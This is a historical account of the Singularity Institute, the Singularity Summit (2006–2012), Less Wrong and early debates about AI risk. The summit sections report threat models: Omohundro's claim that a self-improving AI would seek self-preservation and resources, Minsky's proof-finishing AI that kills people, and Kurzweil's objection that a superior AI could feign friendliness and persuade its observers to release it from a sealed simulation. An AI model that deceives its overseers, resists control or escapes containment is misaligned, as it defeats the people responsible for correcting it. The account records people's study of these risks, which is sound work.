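# The Singularity Summit and the Less Wrong community in the Bay Area around 2010, and their part in early thinking about AI risk

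## The people, organisations and ideas before 2010

The Singularity Summit was a public conference on the future of intelligence and technology. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit, held it every year from 2006 to 2012. In 2009 the self-taught artificial intelligence (AI) theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started Less Wrong, a website for discussing human reasoning and AI. Around 2010 the conference and the website drew largely on the same few hundred people. Most lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, others in New York and Oxford, and many also knew one another from dinners and shared houses. They wanted to know what machines smarter than people would do. Many thought such machines might wipe out humanity, a danger few AI scientists then took seriously.

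Most of the main arguments, and several of the main people, came from email lists of the 1990s, before the Singularity Summit or Less Wrong existed.

### The Extropians

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human ability. One of its main meeting places in the 1990s was the Extropians list, an email forum with strong libertarian leanings. According to *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its prominent members included Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Some of them still debate each other, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes an online debate about AI between Yudkowsky and three other veterans of the list.

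In 1998 Hanson tried to get the list to properly examine Vernor Vinge's idea of a coming "Singularity", a point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable by present methods. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had spoken of it since the 1980s. Hanson recalls in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, among them Bostrom, Minsky, Drexler, Yudkowsky and the statistician I. J. Good. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone on the list could join in from 6 to 20 September.

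Vinge had little time for the open discussion, and on 11 September Yudkowsky (1998), who turned nineteen that day, offered in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* to defend the idea in Vinge's place. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's assumptions too unusual to represent Vinge's. Six days later, in the same thread, Hanson (1998) remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend "explosive growth", meaning sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy. He asked Yudkowsky which growth processes he would accept as analogies, and suggested several, including the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities and the progress of science. Yudkowsky protested that he was not alone, and claimed Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec as allies. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, then asked whether they all meant the same thing by a "strong singularity",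 and why he could find no coherent analysis of it that had passed an editor. Ten years later he was still pressing Yudkowsky for better evidence, in the exchange that the institute published as Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

### Three meanings of "Singularity"

Hanson had good reason to ask what people meant by "Singularity", because by 2007 the word covered at least three different theses. Yudkowsky separated them that year in a post on the blog of the Singularity Institute, which took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. For each thesis, he distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one.

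The school of *accelerating change* starts from the observation that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect the next fifty years to bring roughly as much change as the last fifty will underestimate it. The strong form of the thesis is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given invention will arrive. Its best-known advocate is the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. He extrapolates from trends such as Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and the improving resolution of brain scans, and according to the Less Wrong wiki, he arrives at 2045 as the date of the Singularity.

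Vinge's version of the Singularity is the *event horizon*. It starts from the idea that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far. Once technology produces something smarter than humans, the future will differ in kind from the past, in ways that go beyond new gadgets. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. Predicting where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing chess as well as Deep Blue, and predicting what a mind that surpasses people at everything will do would likewise require being as smart as that mind.

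The idea of an *intelligence explosion* goes back to a paper that Good published in 1965. If intelligence produces technology, and technology can produce greater intelligence, the two form a loop in which machines can design better machines, which can then improve on their own successors. In Yudkowsky's strong version, this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction. People in the scene called this "foom" or, more soberly, a "hard takeoff", meaning an explosion that happens within days or months, too fast for people to react.

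The comparison with a chain reaction assumes that each improvement in a system's intelligence makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements of about the same size. If *k* is less than 1, the process stops after about 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in total, or ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* stays above 1, each round is larger than the one before, and growth continues until it meets physical limits. The process would also run on transistors, which are far faster than neurons. Sustained growth therefore requires *k* to exceed 1 and to stay there after the system has made the easy improvements. Yudkowsky's post gave no way to measure *k*.

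He argued that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is predicting the actions of minds that, on the strong event-horizon view, nobody can predict. The forecaster is also assuming that progress will keep to its old curve after much faster thinkers have taken over the research, which an intelligence explosion rules out.

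A person can hold one of these views and reject the rest. A reader of Kurzweil may expect human-level machines in the 2040s and foresee continued exponential progress rather than an explosion. Yudkowsky expected an explosion but did not think it had to follow a smooth exponential. He also could not accept the strong event horizon, since anyone who hopes to set the goals of a superhuman mind must believe that something about its behaviour is predictable. Deep Blue's engineers, for example, could not predict its moves, but they could safely expect it to try to win. Outsiders often missed the distinction between these views. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer admits that an earlier conversation, in 2008, went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

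### An institute to build superintelligence

Yudkowsky enjoyed the Extropians but found them impractical. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) repeated three common complaints about their mailing list: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He proposed a smaller list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He would vet the members himself, but would relax his standards for "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. The charter excluded philosophy, ethics, morality and whether a given future was desirable in principle. He considered such questions legitimate but, at the time, not part of the work, and referred them to the Extropians.

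(Chronologies of the scene need some care here. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* has the list opening on 11 March 1999, a date that stands in the charter itself. Yudkowsky sent out his announcement on 5 April and asked people not to post before 11 April. The charter also specifies a Sunday, which fits April and not March.)

That September, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky asked the Extropians how two older futurist nonprofits had found their first funders and volunteers, and added that they could surely guess why he wanted to know. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institution for reaching the Singularity, and he posted the plan to the lists on 1 January 2000. Another mailing list, SL4, carried its first message on 6 February. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from a scale Yudkowsky devised to rank people by the future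 technologies they could contemplate calmly. He told the Extropians that a person at level two could think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair". SL4 was for people who no longer needed to argue about whether superintelligence was possible. Its subjects included existential risks, dangers that could kill all people or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. It was more tightly run than its parent list, and in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one.

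Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian Atkins's money. Within weeks Natasha Vita-More, a leading Extropian, asked whether its purpose was to research the coming Singularity or to exercise a belief system. Atkins (2000) records Yudkowsky's answer in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Yudkowsky added that analysis had already shown this was much more promising than any other course, and that time was valuable.

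The institute's tax filings for its early years give a slightly different purpose, to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A nonprofit normally completes a tax return after the year it covers, so the wording, including the capital letter on "Friendly", may well reflect what Yudkowsky thought by 2001 rather than what he thought in July 2000.

### Friendly AI

In 1997 Yudkowsky believed that any superintelligence would do what was right. He reconstructs his reasoning in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, on the site Read the Sequences. He reasoned that if life has a meaning, a superintelligence would find it and act on it, and if life has none, nothing is right or wrong, so that case can be ignored. Building a superintelligence was therefore the right thing to do if anything was, and nobody had a legitimate reason to fight over who built it. He later traced the error to an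 unexamined assumption that rightness was the same thing as an argument that would compel every possible mind.

In 2000 it occurred to Yudkowsky that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. They would have a motive to oppose his project and support one that respected their wish, a conflict of interest he believed he had ruled out. Brian Atkins was presumably one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money under false pretences. So he began to design a fallback morality in case superintelligences did not derive their motives from pure logic, which he thought unlikely. For the first time he had to work out how a programmer would write a morality into a machine, and the more he worked on it, the less he could believe that the machine would develop one by itself.

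Yudkowsky told this story in 2008 to teach his readers a lesson about reasoning, and people tend to tidy their mistakes when they turn them into lessons. But messages from the time support the outline. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) reminded the Extropians that he had set aside his main design paper the previous September to write "a small subpaper" on Friendly AI. His blunt reply to Vita-More came that same month. The subpaper took eight months and grew to twice the length of everything else in the parent work. In a message to SL4, Yudkowsky (2004) referred to his old mistake about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

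Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features that would produce a benevolent AI and analysed how its psychology would differ from that of people. He used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI designed so that its goals start out good for humanity and stay good as it improves itself by rewriting its own code. One of the failures he discussed was the "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal overrides the goal it was meant to serve.

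According to Yudkowsky, Minsky suggested that an AI told to prove the Goldbach conjecture, an old unsolved problem about prime numbers, might kill everyone to stop them from interfering with the proof. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, took this as a sign that Minsky had not got very far, and harshly dismissed him. Writers on AI risk have used very similar examples ever since, because they show in one sentence that an AI can be dangerous without malice.

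Ben Goertzel was a more useful critic. His company Webmind was trying to build what Goertzel (2001), in *Webmind*, called "real AI", a program with general intelligence, rather than the specialised systems most researchers worked on. (This was later called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do.) He and Yudkowsky discussed Friendly AI on SL4 in 2000. Goertzel imagined a system that grew smarter slowly and remained part of a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that the rise would be very rapid, or at least that a careful designer should prepare for that case. Goertzel, in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, also doubted that friendliness would last. He expected the first self-replicating AIs to want friendly offspring, but was much less sure about the 99th generation.

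Speed mattered so much because if AI improves over decades, its makers can watch each version and correct the next, but if it improves in a week, they have to get the first version right. The Wisconsin computer scientist Bill Hibbard also argued with the institute on SL4, over regulation and democratic control. His page *SIAI critique* records that Goertzel attributed much of that disagreement, too, to different guesses about speed.

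For two years Friendly AI remained an addition to the old plan. When the institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky still described its long-term purpose as implementing the Singularity directly (*Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*). He planned to start programming as soon as there was money. In July the institute launched Flare, a programming language for this work, but cancelled the project in 2003.

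*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how, late in 2002, Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. Until then he had compared himself with rivals, reasoning that if other projects ignored safety altogether, the most careful one should hurry. He now thought this was a mistake, because even the best project under way could still kill everybody. He decided not to go ahead until he knew positively that it was safe, and he had to tell a field that respected working code that he was not ready to write any.

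Shane Legg, an AI researcher who would co-found DeepMind in 2010, objected in the comments. He thought that someone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness before building an AGI probably would not finish first. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. This addressed the race but did not answer Legg's point about method, which was strong because nobody in 2008 knew what kind of system a theory of friendliness would have to fit. A ruder commenter compared the plan to thinking about the Great American Novel for a lifetime and then writing it down.

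The institute still aimed to build such a machine. From 2007 its official purpose was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and to foster a community of researchers around it. But working out the theory of a safe design now came before writing the code.

### From Overcoming Bias to Less Wrong

In April 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the Singularity Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers with a book on the theory and practice of rationality. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and the institute moved from Atlanta to the Bay Area in February 2005. The book took longer and was published in a different form.

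In November 2006 Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog on why people believe false things and how they might stop. Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces an early list of contributors, which includes Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the economist Justin Wolfers and several old Extropians. Yudkowsky wrote for the blog at great length over the next two years. His posts on probability, evidence, self-deception, physics and ethics became known as the Sequences, which he completed in April 2009.

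Yudkowsky, who feared AI, wrote about rationality partly for recruitment and partly because of his own history. In 1997 he had been clever and well read, and had used both advantages to defend a belief that he later thought could have killed everyone. No experiment would have corrected him, since the decisive test of a superintelligence is to switch it on. If people have to get such a question right by argument alone, their safety depends on how well they reason. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates the start of his training as a rationalist to the moment when he saw his mistake. Readers at the time also suggested that the blog was his attempt at human enhancement by simple means, though one of them said he had denied it.

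Yudkowsky's posts from Overcoming Bias provided the first material for Less Wrong. The domain was registered on 10 December 2008, a test version was running by 26 February 2009, and other people could post from 5 March. Unlike a conventional blog, the site let readers vote on posts and comments. Its users came to call themselves rationalists, a name unrelated to the philosophical school of Descartes and Leibniz. In its review of 2009, the institute called Less Wrong a key venue for recruitment and reported that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. The term Friendly AI also appeared, with a citation of Yudkowsky, in the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in December 2009.

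### Who was who

Nine people recur in the events that follow. Most of the dates below come from Timelines.

| Person | Part in the story |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder and research fellow of the Singularity Institute; founder of Less Wrong and author of the Sequences |
| Michael Vassar | President of the institute from February 2009 until early 2012, when he left to run a personalised-medicine company |
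| Anna Salamon | Researcher at the institute; later a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Intern at the institute in April 2011 and its executive director from that November until 2015 |
| Robin Hanson | Economist at George Mason University; founder of Overcoming Bias and Yudkowsky's chief opponent on the speed of an intelligence explosion |
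| Ben Goertzel | Head of Webmind until it closed in April 2001; the institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010; later a public critic of what he called its "Scary Idea" |
| Peter Thiel | Investor and co-founder of PayPal; matched $100,000 of donations to the institute in the winter of 2005–06 and joined its board of advisors in February 2006 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Programmer and co-founder of Skype; with Edwin Evans, offered to match up to $125,000 of donations in the winter of 2010–11 |
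| Shane Legg | AI researcher from New Zealand and former employee of Goertzel's Webmind; co-founder of DeepMind |

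## The Singularity Summit, 2006 to 2012

In 2006 the Singularity Institute moved discussion of its subject from the mailing lists to a large public hall. Its press release of 13 April, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), announced that the institute and Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program would hold a free one-day event in the university's Memorial Auditorium on 13 May. Kurzweil, whose bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* had come out the year before, would give the keynote.

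### Founders, money and attendance

Accounts differ slightly on who founded the summit. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a web page listing all seven years' talks, names the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel. Singularity University (2012), a training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, credited the institute in one paragraph of a press release and only Kurzweil and Thiel in another. In practice, Kurzweil brought in his readers, Thiel provided money, and Tyler Emerson, then the institute's executive director, led the organising.

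In the San Francisco Chronicle report *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, Abate (2007) called Thiel a principal backer of the second summit. In *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, the longevity blog Fight Aging! credited Emerson with turning a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group. Vassar later took over as host, with Amy Willey as organiser.

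| Date | Place | Capacity or forecast | Estimate by someone present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Memorial Auditorium, Stanford | About 1,800 seats | More than 1,800 |
| 8–9 September 2007 | Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | More than 700 | About 600 |
| 2008 | San Jose | – | – |
| 3–4 October 2009 | 92nd Street Y, New York | – | More than 800; about 900 |
| August 2010 | Hyatt Regency, San Francisco | – | – |
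| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | – | – |
| 13–14 October 2012 | Masonic Center, San Francisco | – | – |

The attendance figure for 2006 is the least reliable. *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006), an events listing, gives the number of seats. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quotes a participant who had worked with Emerson and reported "1,800+ seats filled" and another 1,000 people on the waiting list. The reported attendance is so close to the capacity that it may be the capacity itself rather than a count, since free events usually have some empty chairs.

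Abate's figure for 2007 was a forecast. Bailey (2007), who covered the event for the libertarian magazine Reason in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the crowd at about 600. In 2009 he estimated about 900 in New York, while Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, for Forbes, reported more than 800. The institute's own claims are not tied to a particular year. According to MIRI's page, the summit "regularly" attracted over 800 people, and a notice that the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA circulated before a visit from the institute gives a figure of about 1,000. So 600 to 900 is a fair range for 2007 and 2009, and the later summits may have been similar in size.

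Even the lower figure is larger than the circle of a few hundred people who knew one another. Myers had lunch with two London hedge fund managers who had flown in because they considered the Singularity vital to their long-term investments. A weekend ticket cost $498 that year. Eight hundred full-price tickets would have brought in just under $400,000, but the number of people who paid full price is unknown. The institute's staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the summit brought in slightly more money than it cost. They also listed "evangelism" among their activities, meaning getting more people interested and preparing for a future Friendly AI team. Judging by this evidence, the conference helped the institute more by attracting people than by raising money.

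### The speakers

The programme was broad from the beginning. In 2006 Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risk, Drexler on nanotechnology, the Stanford roboticist Sebastian Thrun on self-driving cars and the environmentalist Bill McKibben on "being good enough". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used his own cartoons to argue against Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds to computers, according to an audience member's account, *short attention span theater* (2006).

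Later programmes added ageing research, brain implants, personal genomics, economics and a lot of popular science. Speakers in 2011 included David Ferrucci, who led the team behind IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, and Ken Jennings, one of the champions Watson had beaten. The Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov presented a project called "Immortality 2045". Kurzweil spoke at all seven summits and Yudkowsky at five.

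The 2007 summit had nineteen individual talks, not counting welcomes, panels and the dialogue with Kurzweil. About five dealt with danger from AI: those of Yudkowsky (on Friendly AI), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall, the sociologist James Hughes and Charles Harper of the Templeton Foundation. In 2012 only one of the fourteen individual talks did, Muehlhauser's, although two or three others may have touched on it. The comparison is rough because the 2007 count draws on Bailey's report of what the speakers said, while the 2012 count rests mostly on titles. None of the titles on the 2008 list is about the danger, and Yudkowsky is not among the speakers listed.

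The 2007 talks were also where the audience heard the most developed arguments. Omohundro's started from the claim that an AI able to improve itself would become an ultra-rational economic agent. Such an agent has a utility function, a measure of how much it values each outcome, and it would have four drives:

- efficiency, because waste leaves less for its goals;
- self-preservation, including protection of the utility function itself;
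- acquisition, because more resources serve almost any goal;
- creativity, in the search for new ways to satisfy the utility function.

The third drive makes an AI compete with humanity even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. This argument generalises Minsky's example of a machine that kills people to finish a proof. Omohundro's remedy was to teach AIs human values such as love, compassion and beauty, but it was much less developed than the argument. He did not explain how a programmer would write "compassion" into a utility function, the problem Yudkowsky had been working on since 2000.

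Hall and Yudkowsky both argued against fixed moral rules. Hall asked his audience to imagine applying the Code of Hammurabi to the Enron fraud. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI with the values of the ancient Greeks would have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. Hall preferred to give AIs something like a conscience, and to publish their source code so that outsiders could inspect it. Hughes ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. According to what appears to be the institute's transcript of his talk, he thought AGI "probably very dangerous" and suggested that only governments might be allowed to own such systems, as with nuclear weapons. Bailey objected that governments are dangerous too, and that nobody could permanently prevent others from building AIs in secret.

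The speakers agreed much less about timing. Peter Voss, who ran Adaptive A.I., expected superintelligent AI "almost certainly" within ten years and quite likely within five, and was wrong on both counts. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress in general was accelerating, because world economic output had grown at a steady 1.6 percent a year for a century. Kurzweil, who took part by video, replied that his curves described information technology and that output figures missed improvements in quality. This was a reasonable defence of the curves, but it narrowed the thesis, because faster computers need not make everything else advance faster.

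### New York, 2009

The fourth summit was the first that the institute held outside the Bay Area. Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009* reproduces the full programme, which lists about thirty items over two days, along with extracts from press reports. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal of technology and society, was openly critical of the movement and found most of the first day's talks dry, technical and too short.

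Salamon gave the first talk after Vassar's introduction and the last talk of the conference. *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, another of Bailey's reports for Reason, summarised her case. A smarter intelligence might get rid of people because their matter was not arranged in the best way for its goals. Controlling an intelligence explosion once it had begun would be like putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb, so designers had to settle the goals beforehand. She called a friendly superintelligence the "hardest goal humans have ever tried". Khan, a science blogger who already knew the institute's work, found little new and thought she had rushed the end (*Singularity Summit 2009*, 2009). The bomb comparison assumes a hard takeoff, which Hanson, who was also on the programme, disputed.

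The philosopher David Chalmers, then at the Australian National University, proposed a way to test an AI before releasing it. Engineers would evolve programs inside a simulated world and select the most intelligent. Once these programs matched human intelligence, they could build more intelligent successors, which could do the same in turn. The simulation would have to be "leak-proof", so that nothing inside could learn of the outside world and escape before people knew whether it was benign.

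Kurzweil objected that nobody could build such a sealed simulation. To find out whether the AI was friendly, people would have to look inside, and an AI far smarter than its observers would notice them and talk them into letting it out. It could also pretend to be friendly until then. The objection is strong because engineers would learn nothing from a perfectly sealed simulation, even though it would be safe, and every observation that informs them about the AI also gives it a possible way to influence them.

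Chalmers also discussed uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer. He saw no reason in principle why silicon should be less able than neurons to support consciousness. He found it harder to say whether the upload would be the same person. Zimmer reported in *Can You Live Forever?* that Chalmers preferred to replace the brain neuron by neuron while its owner stayed awake. Chalmers also considered reconstructing people who had already died, using the records they had left behind. On an optimistic view, waking up as such a copy would be no worse than waking up after a night's sleep.

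Several talks came from academic AI and had no obvious connection with danger. Marcus Hutter, also of the Australian National University, spoke on the foundations of intelligent agents. Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-director of IDSIA, presented "compression progress" as the principle behind curiosity, art, science and humour. Roughly, a mind finds data interesting while it is still learning to describe them more briefly. Hanson asked how society identifies experts and when this works, which was relevant to an audience choosing between Kurzweil's confidence and Norvig's doubts. According to The New Atlantis, the moderator of a panel on scientific method afterwards asked Hanson and two others whether scientists should still do science at all rather than devote themselves to achieving AI.

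Thiel began his talk on the second day with a show of hands on seven possible disasters. Two reporters estimated the result by eye.

| Scenario | Reason | The New Atlantis |
|---|---|---|
| Robots kill everyone | 5% | Perhaps 10% |
| Runaway biotechnology or bioterrorism | 30% | 30% |
| Self-replicating nanomachines consume all organic matter | 5% | – |
| War in the Middle East spreads or escalates | 25% | 20% |
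| A totalitarian state | 10% | 15% |
| Runaway global warming | 5% | – |
| The Singularity takes too long | 30% | 30% |

Bailey's figures add up to 110 percent, so either some people raised their hands twice or the estimates are loose. Even so, at most one person in ten chose a disaster caused by AI, and about three times as many were worried about delay, at a conference run by an organisation whose purpose was to prevent such a disaster.

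Thiel sided with the people who feared delay. He argued that credit is a claim on future growth, so a society that has borrowed heavily needs growth to remain stable. American real wages had not grown since 1973, and he saw the 2008 financial crisis as a symptom of disappointing technological progress. Without much faster progress, he said, Americans might have to save 40 percent of their income and retire at 80. He thought a "good" Singularity would supply the missing growth.

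The New Atlantis's blogger asked Thiel what would happen when growth reached its limits. Thiel answered that people would have to deal with those limits when they came. This was a weak reply, because by his own account a later collapse would follow even heavier borrowing. A reader of the blog disputed Thiel's figures and pointed out that average working hours had fallen from 1,888 a year in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008. Another reader made a better argument for speed, that more capable technology would help against natural catastrophes such as pandemics and meteors.

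Thiel's fear did not strictly contradict the institute's, because he wanted a *good* Singularity and Yudkowsky also thought a good one would be immensely valuable. But their fears supported different policies. Yudkowsky was prepared to wait until he knew a superintelligence would be safe, while Thiel, his most prominent backer, told an audience of 800 that waiting might be the greatest danger.

Thiel and Yudkowsky sat on the same panel that afternoon with Aubrey de Grey, who researched ways to stop ageing. Vassar moderated. The New Atlantis recorded the panel as the second-to-last event, though it is sometimes remembered as the last. Vassar asked when each of them had first wanted to change the world. De Grey said he had given up on becoming a great pianist because the world already had plenty of them. Thiel said he had wanted to be an entrepreneur and took up the Singularity once he heard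 of it. Yudkowsky answered that, once he saw the problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world". He said he would have studied human rationality if he had not been needed for work on the Singularity.

They disagreed over how to persuade others. De Grey favoured embarrassing people who defended ageing, whereas Thiel thought these people might have deep-seated reasons and preferred to explain his case patiently. The blogger found Yudkowsky condescending and Thiel the most charming of the four. Nobody on the panel had their views on AI tested.

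Salamon then closed the summit with a rough calculation of how much time a person should spend deciding what to think about. *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, identified her talks and Yudkowsky's as the ones on Friendly AI, and noted that Yudkowsky had done "his usual thing on cognitive biases".

### The press

Many reporters came, and many were friendlier than the subject might suggest. Scienceline's *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone* (2009) promised readers crazy ideas "that may not be so crazy". The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* called the 2010 summit the world's leading forum for serious discussion of such ideas. Its reporter met Vassar at a reception in an apartment borrowed from Thiel. Vassar said that in the future, either robots will kill you and everyone you love, or you will live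 forever.

The greatest success was a cover story in Time, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". MIRI's page dates it to 2010, but Foresight Institute's *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI and nanotechnology* gives the issue date as 21 February 2011. Time's contents page supports the later date, since the same issue covers the Egyptian protests of that winter. The article described the summit of August 2010, which probably explains the error. A passage reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *In 2045, the End of Aging?* (2011) lists psychologists, neuroscientists, nanotechnologists and molecular biologists among those attending.

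Sceptics had two kinds of complaint, the first of which was about the movement. The science writer John Horgan, who had debated Kurzweil at the 2008 summit, warned the following year of "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". Myers wrote of "cargo-cult enthusiasm" and quoted Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended. Rabkin thought human-level AI was nowhere near and had never heard a colleague mention the Singularity. "We don't think about it," he told her. His remark is decent evidence that the subject received little attention in one leading department, but it is not an argument that the danger was unreal.

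Zimmer, a science journalist, made the second and more useful complaint, that Kurzweil's forecasts had a poor record outside computing. Kurzweil had predicted in 1990 that a computer would be world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But in 1999 he also predicted that bioengineered treatments would greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009, and they did not. Zimmer's explanation was that scientific understanding improves more slowly than scientific instruments do. Researchers had sequenced the genomes of 4,087 flu viruses by October 2009, but New Yorkers facing swine flu that month could still only wash their hands and wait for a vaccine.

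This is evidence against the strong thesis of accelerating change, but it counts much less against an intelligence explosion, which doesn't require a smooth curve. Most reporters did not distinguish between the two ideas, and Kurzweil, whom the audience greeted with a standing ovation, was the natural person to write about. So the conference made "the Singularity" widely known, but outsiders gave the institute's own claim little scrutiny. Zimmer ended up more curious than he had been at the start. After interviewing neuroscientists who rejected Kurzweil's timetable but expected drastic changes to the brain, he concluded that he had not drunk "the Singularity Kool-Aid" but had taken a sip. He returned as a speaker in 2012.

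### The last summit and the sale

By then the summit could attract well-known people. The psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman, the animal scientist Temple Grandin and Vinge all appeared in San Francisco in October 2012. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke on AI and "the barrier of meaning". Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, spoke on the promise and peril of the Singularity, and Tallinn gave a talk called "Why Now? A Quest in Metaphysics". One session presented the Thiel Fellows, young people whom Thiel paid to pursue their own projects instead of going to university. They included Christopher Olah, who later became a leading researcher on the inner workings of neural networks and co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

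Julia Galef represented the new Center for Applied Rationality. She argued that evolution gave people quick rules of judgement that often fail in modern life, and that training could help people reason in their own interests. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), her talk brought a volunteer transcriber to tears.

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented a study of AI forecasts that he had written with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute. They used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a timeline. They reported that forecasters in every decade since the 1950s had tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and that experts seemed no better at predicting it than other people. According to a notice later added to the newsletter, an error in the dataset underlies these findings, so the study is no longer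 evidence for either claim or a useful corrective to speakers like Voss.

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had acquired the summit, along with the Singularity Institute brand and the domain singularity.org. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had launched the university with support from Google and NASA, and it taught business and government leaders about fast-moving technologies. It planned a larger event organised around its own courses, from energy and medicine to design. The institute was to co-produce the summit in "some succeeding years" and choose another name.

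Muehlhauser explained in the newsletter that the institute had spent twelve years mainly building a movement, through the summit, Less Wrong and other programmes. It now had enough supporters, and knew enough qualified researchers it could hire if it had the money, to declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The name was another reason. Muehlhauser said in Singularity University's announcement that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion.

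The institute put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, which could not be used for daily expenses. It had tried out such a team a few weeks earlier. From 11 to 17 November, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Barasz worked on a single mathematical problem at its Berkeley office and estimated that their results would yield one to three papers.

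## The August 2010 summit and DeepMind's first investor

In August 2010, the conference returned to San Francisco for a weekend at the Hyatt Regency. One of the speakers was Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist from London who wanted money to build AGI. Thiel became the first major investor in his company, DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 and which became one of the world's leading AI laboratories. The dates do not support the claim that the summit created DeepMind.

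### The other route to the Singularity

Vassar announced in the organisers' press release, *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), that the summit would shift towards neuroscience, biology and the enhancement of human minds, which he called "the other route to the Singularity". Vinge had put forward the idea in a 1993 paper. It is Good's intelligence explosion with people in place of machines, and would presumably run more slowly, because nobody can copy or rewrite a brain as they can a program. A reader of the announcement objected that this was hardly a separate route, since enhanced people and intelligent machines would help each other along.

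The organisers expected "hundreds" of people and named eleven speakers, most of whom fitted the theme. Irene Pepperberg, known for her work with African grey parrots, was to discuss the ethics of making animals more intelligent. Allan Snyder of the University of Sydney applied magnetic pulses to the skull to try to sharpen particular mental skills. Joe Tsien had produced cleverer rats and mice by altering the molecular mechanisms of learning, and Ellen Heber-Katz studied mutant mice that healed unusually well. The best-known speakers were Kurzweil and James Randi, a stage magician who exposed fraudulent psychics. Neither Hassabis nor Shane Legg, his future co-founder, was on the list.

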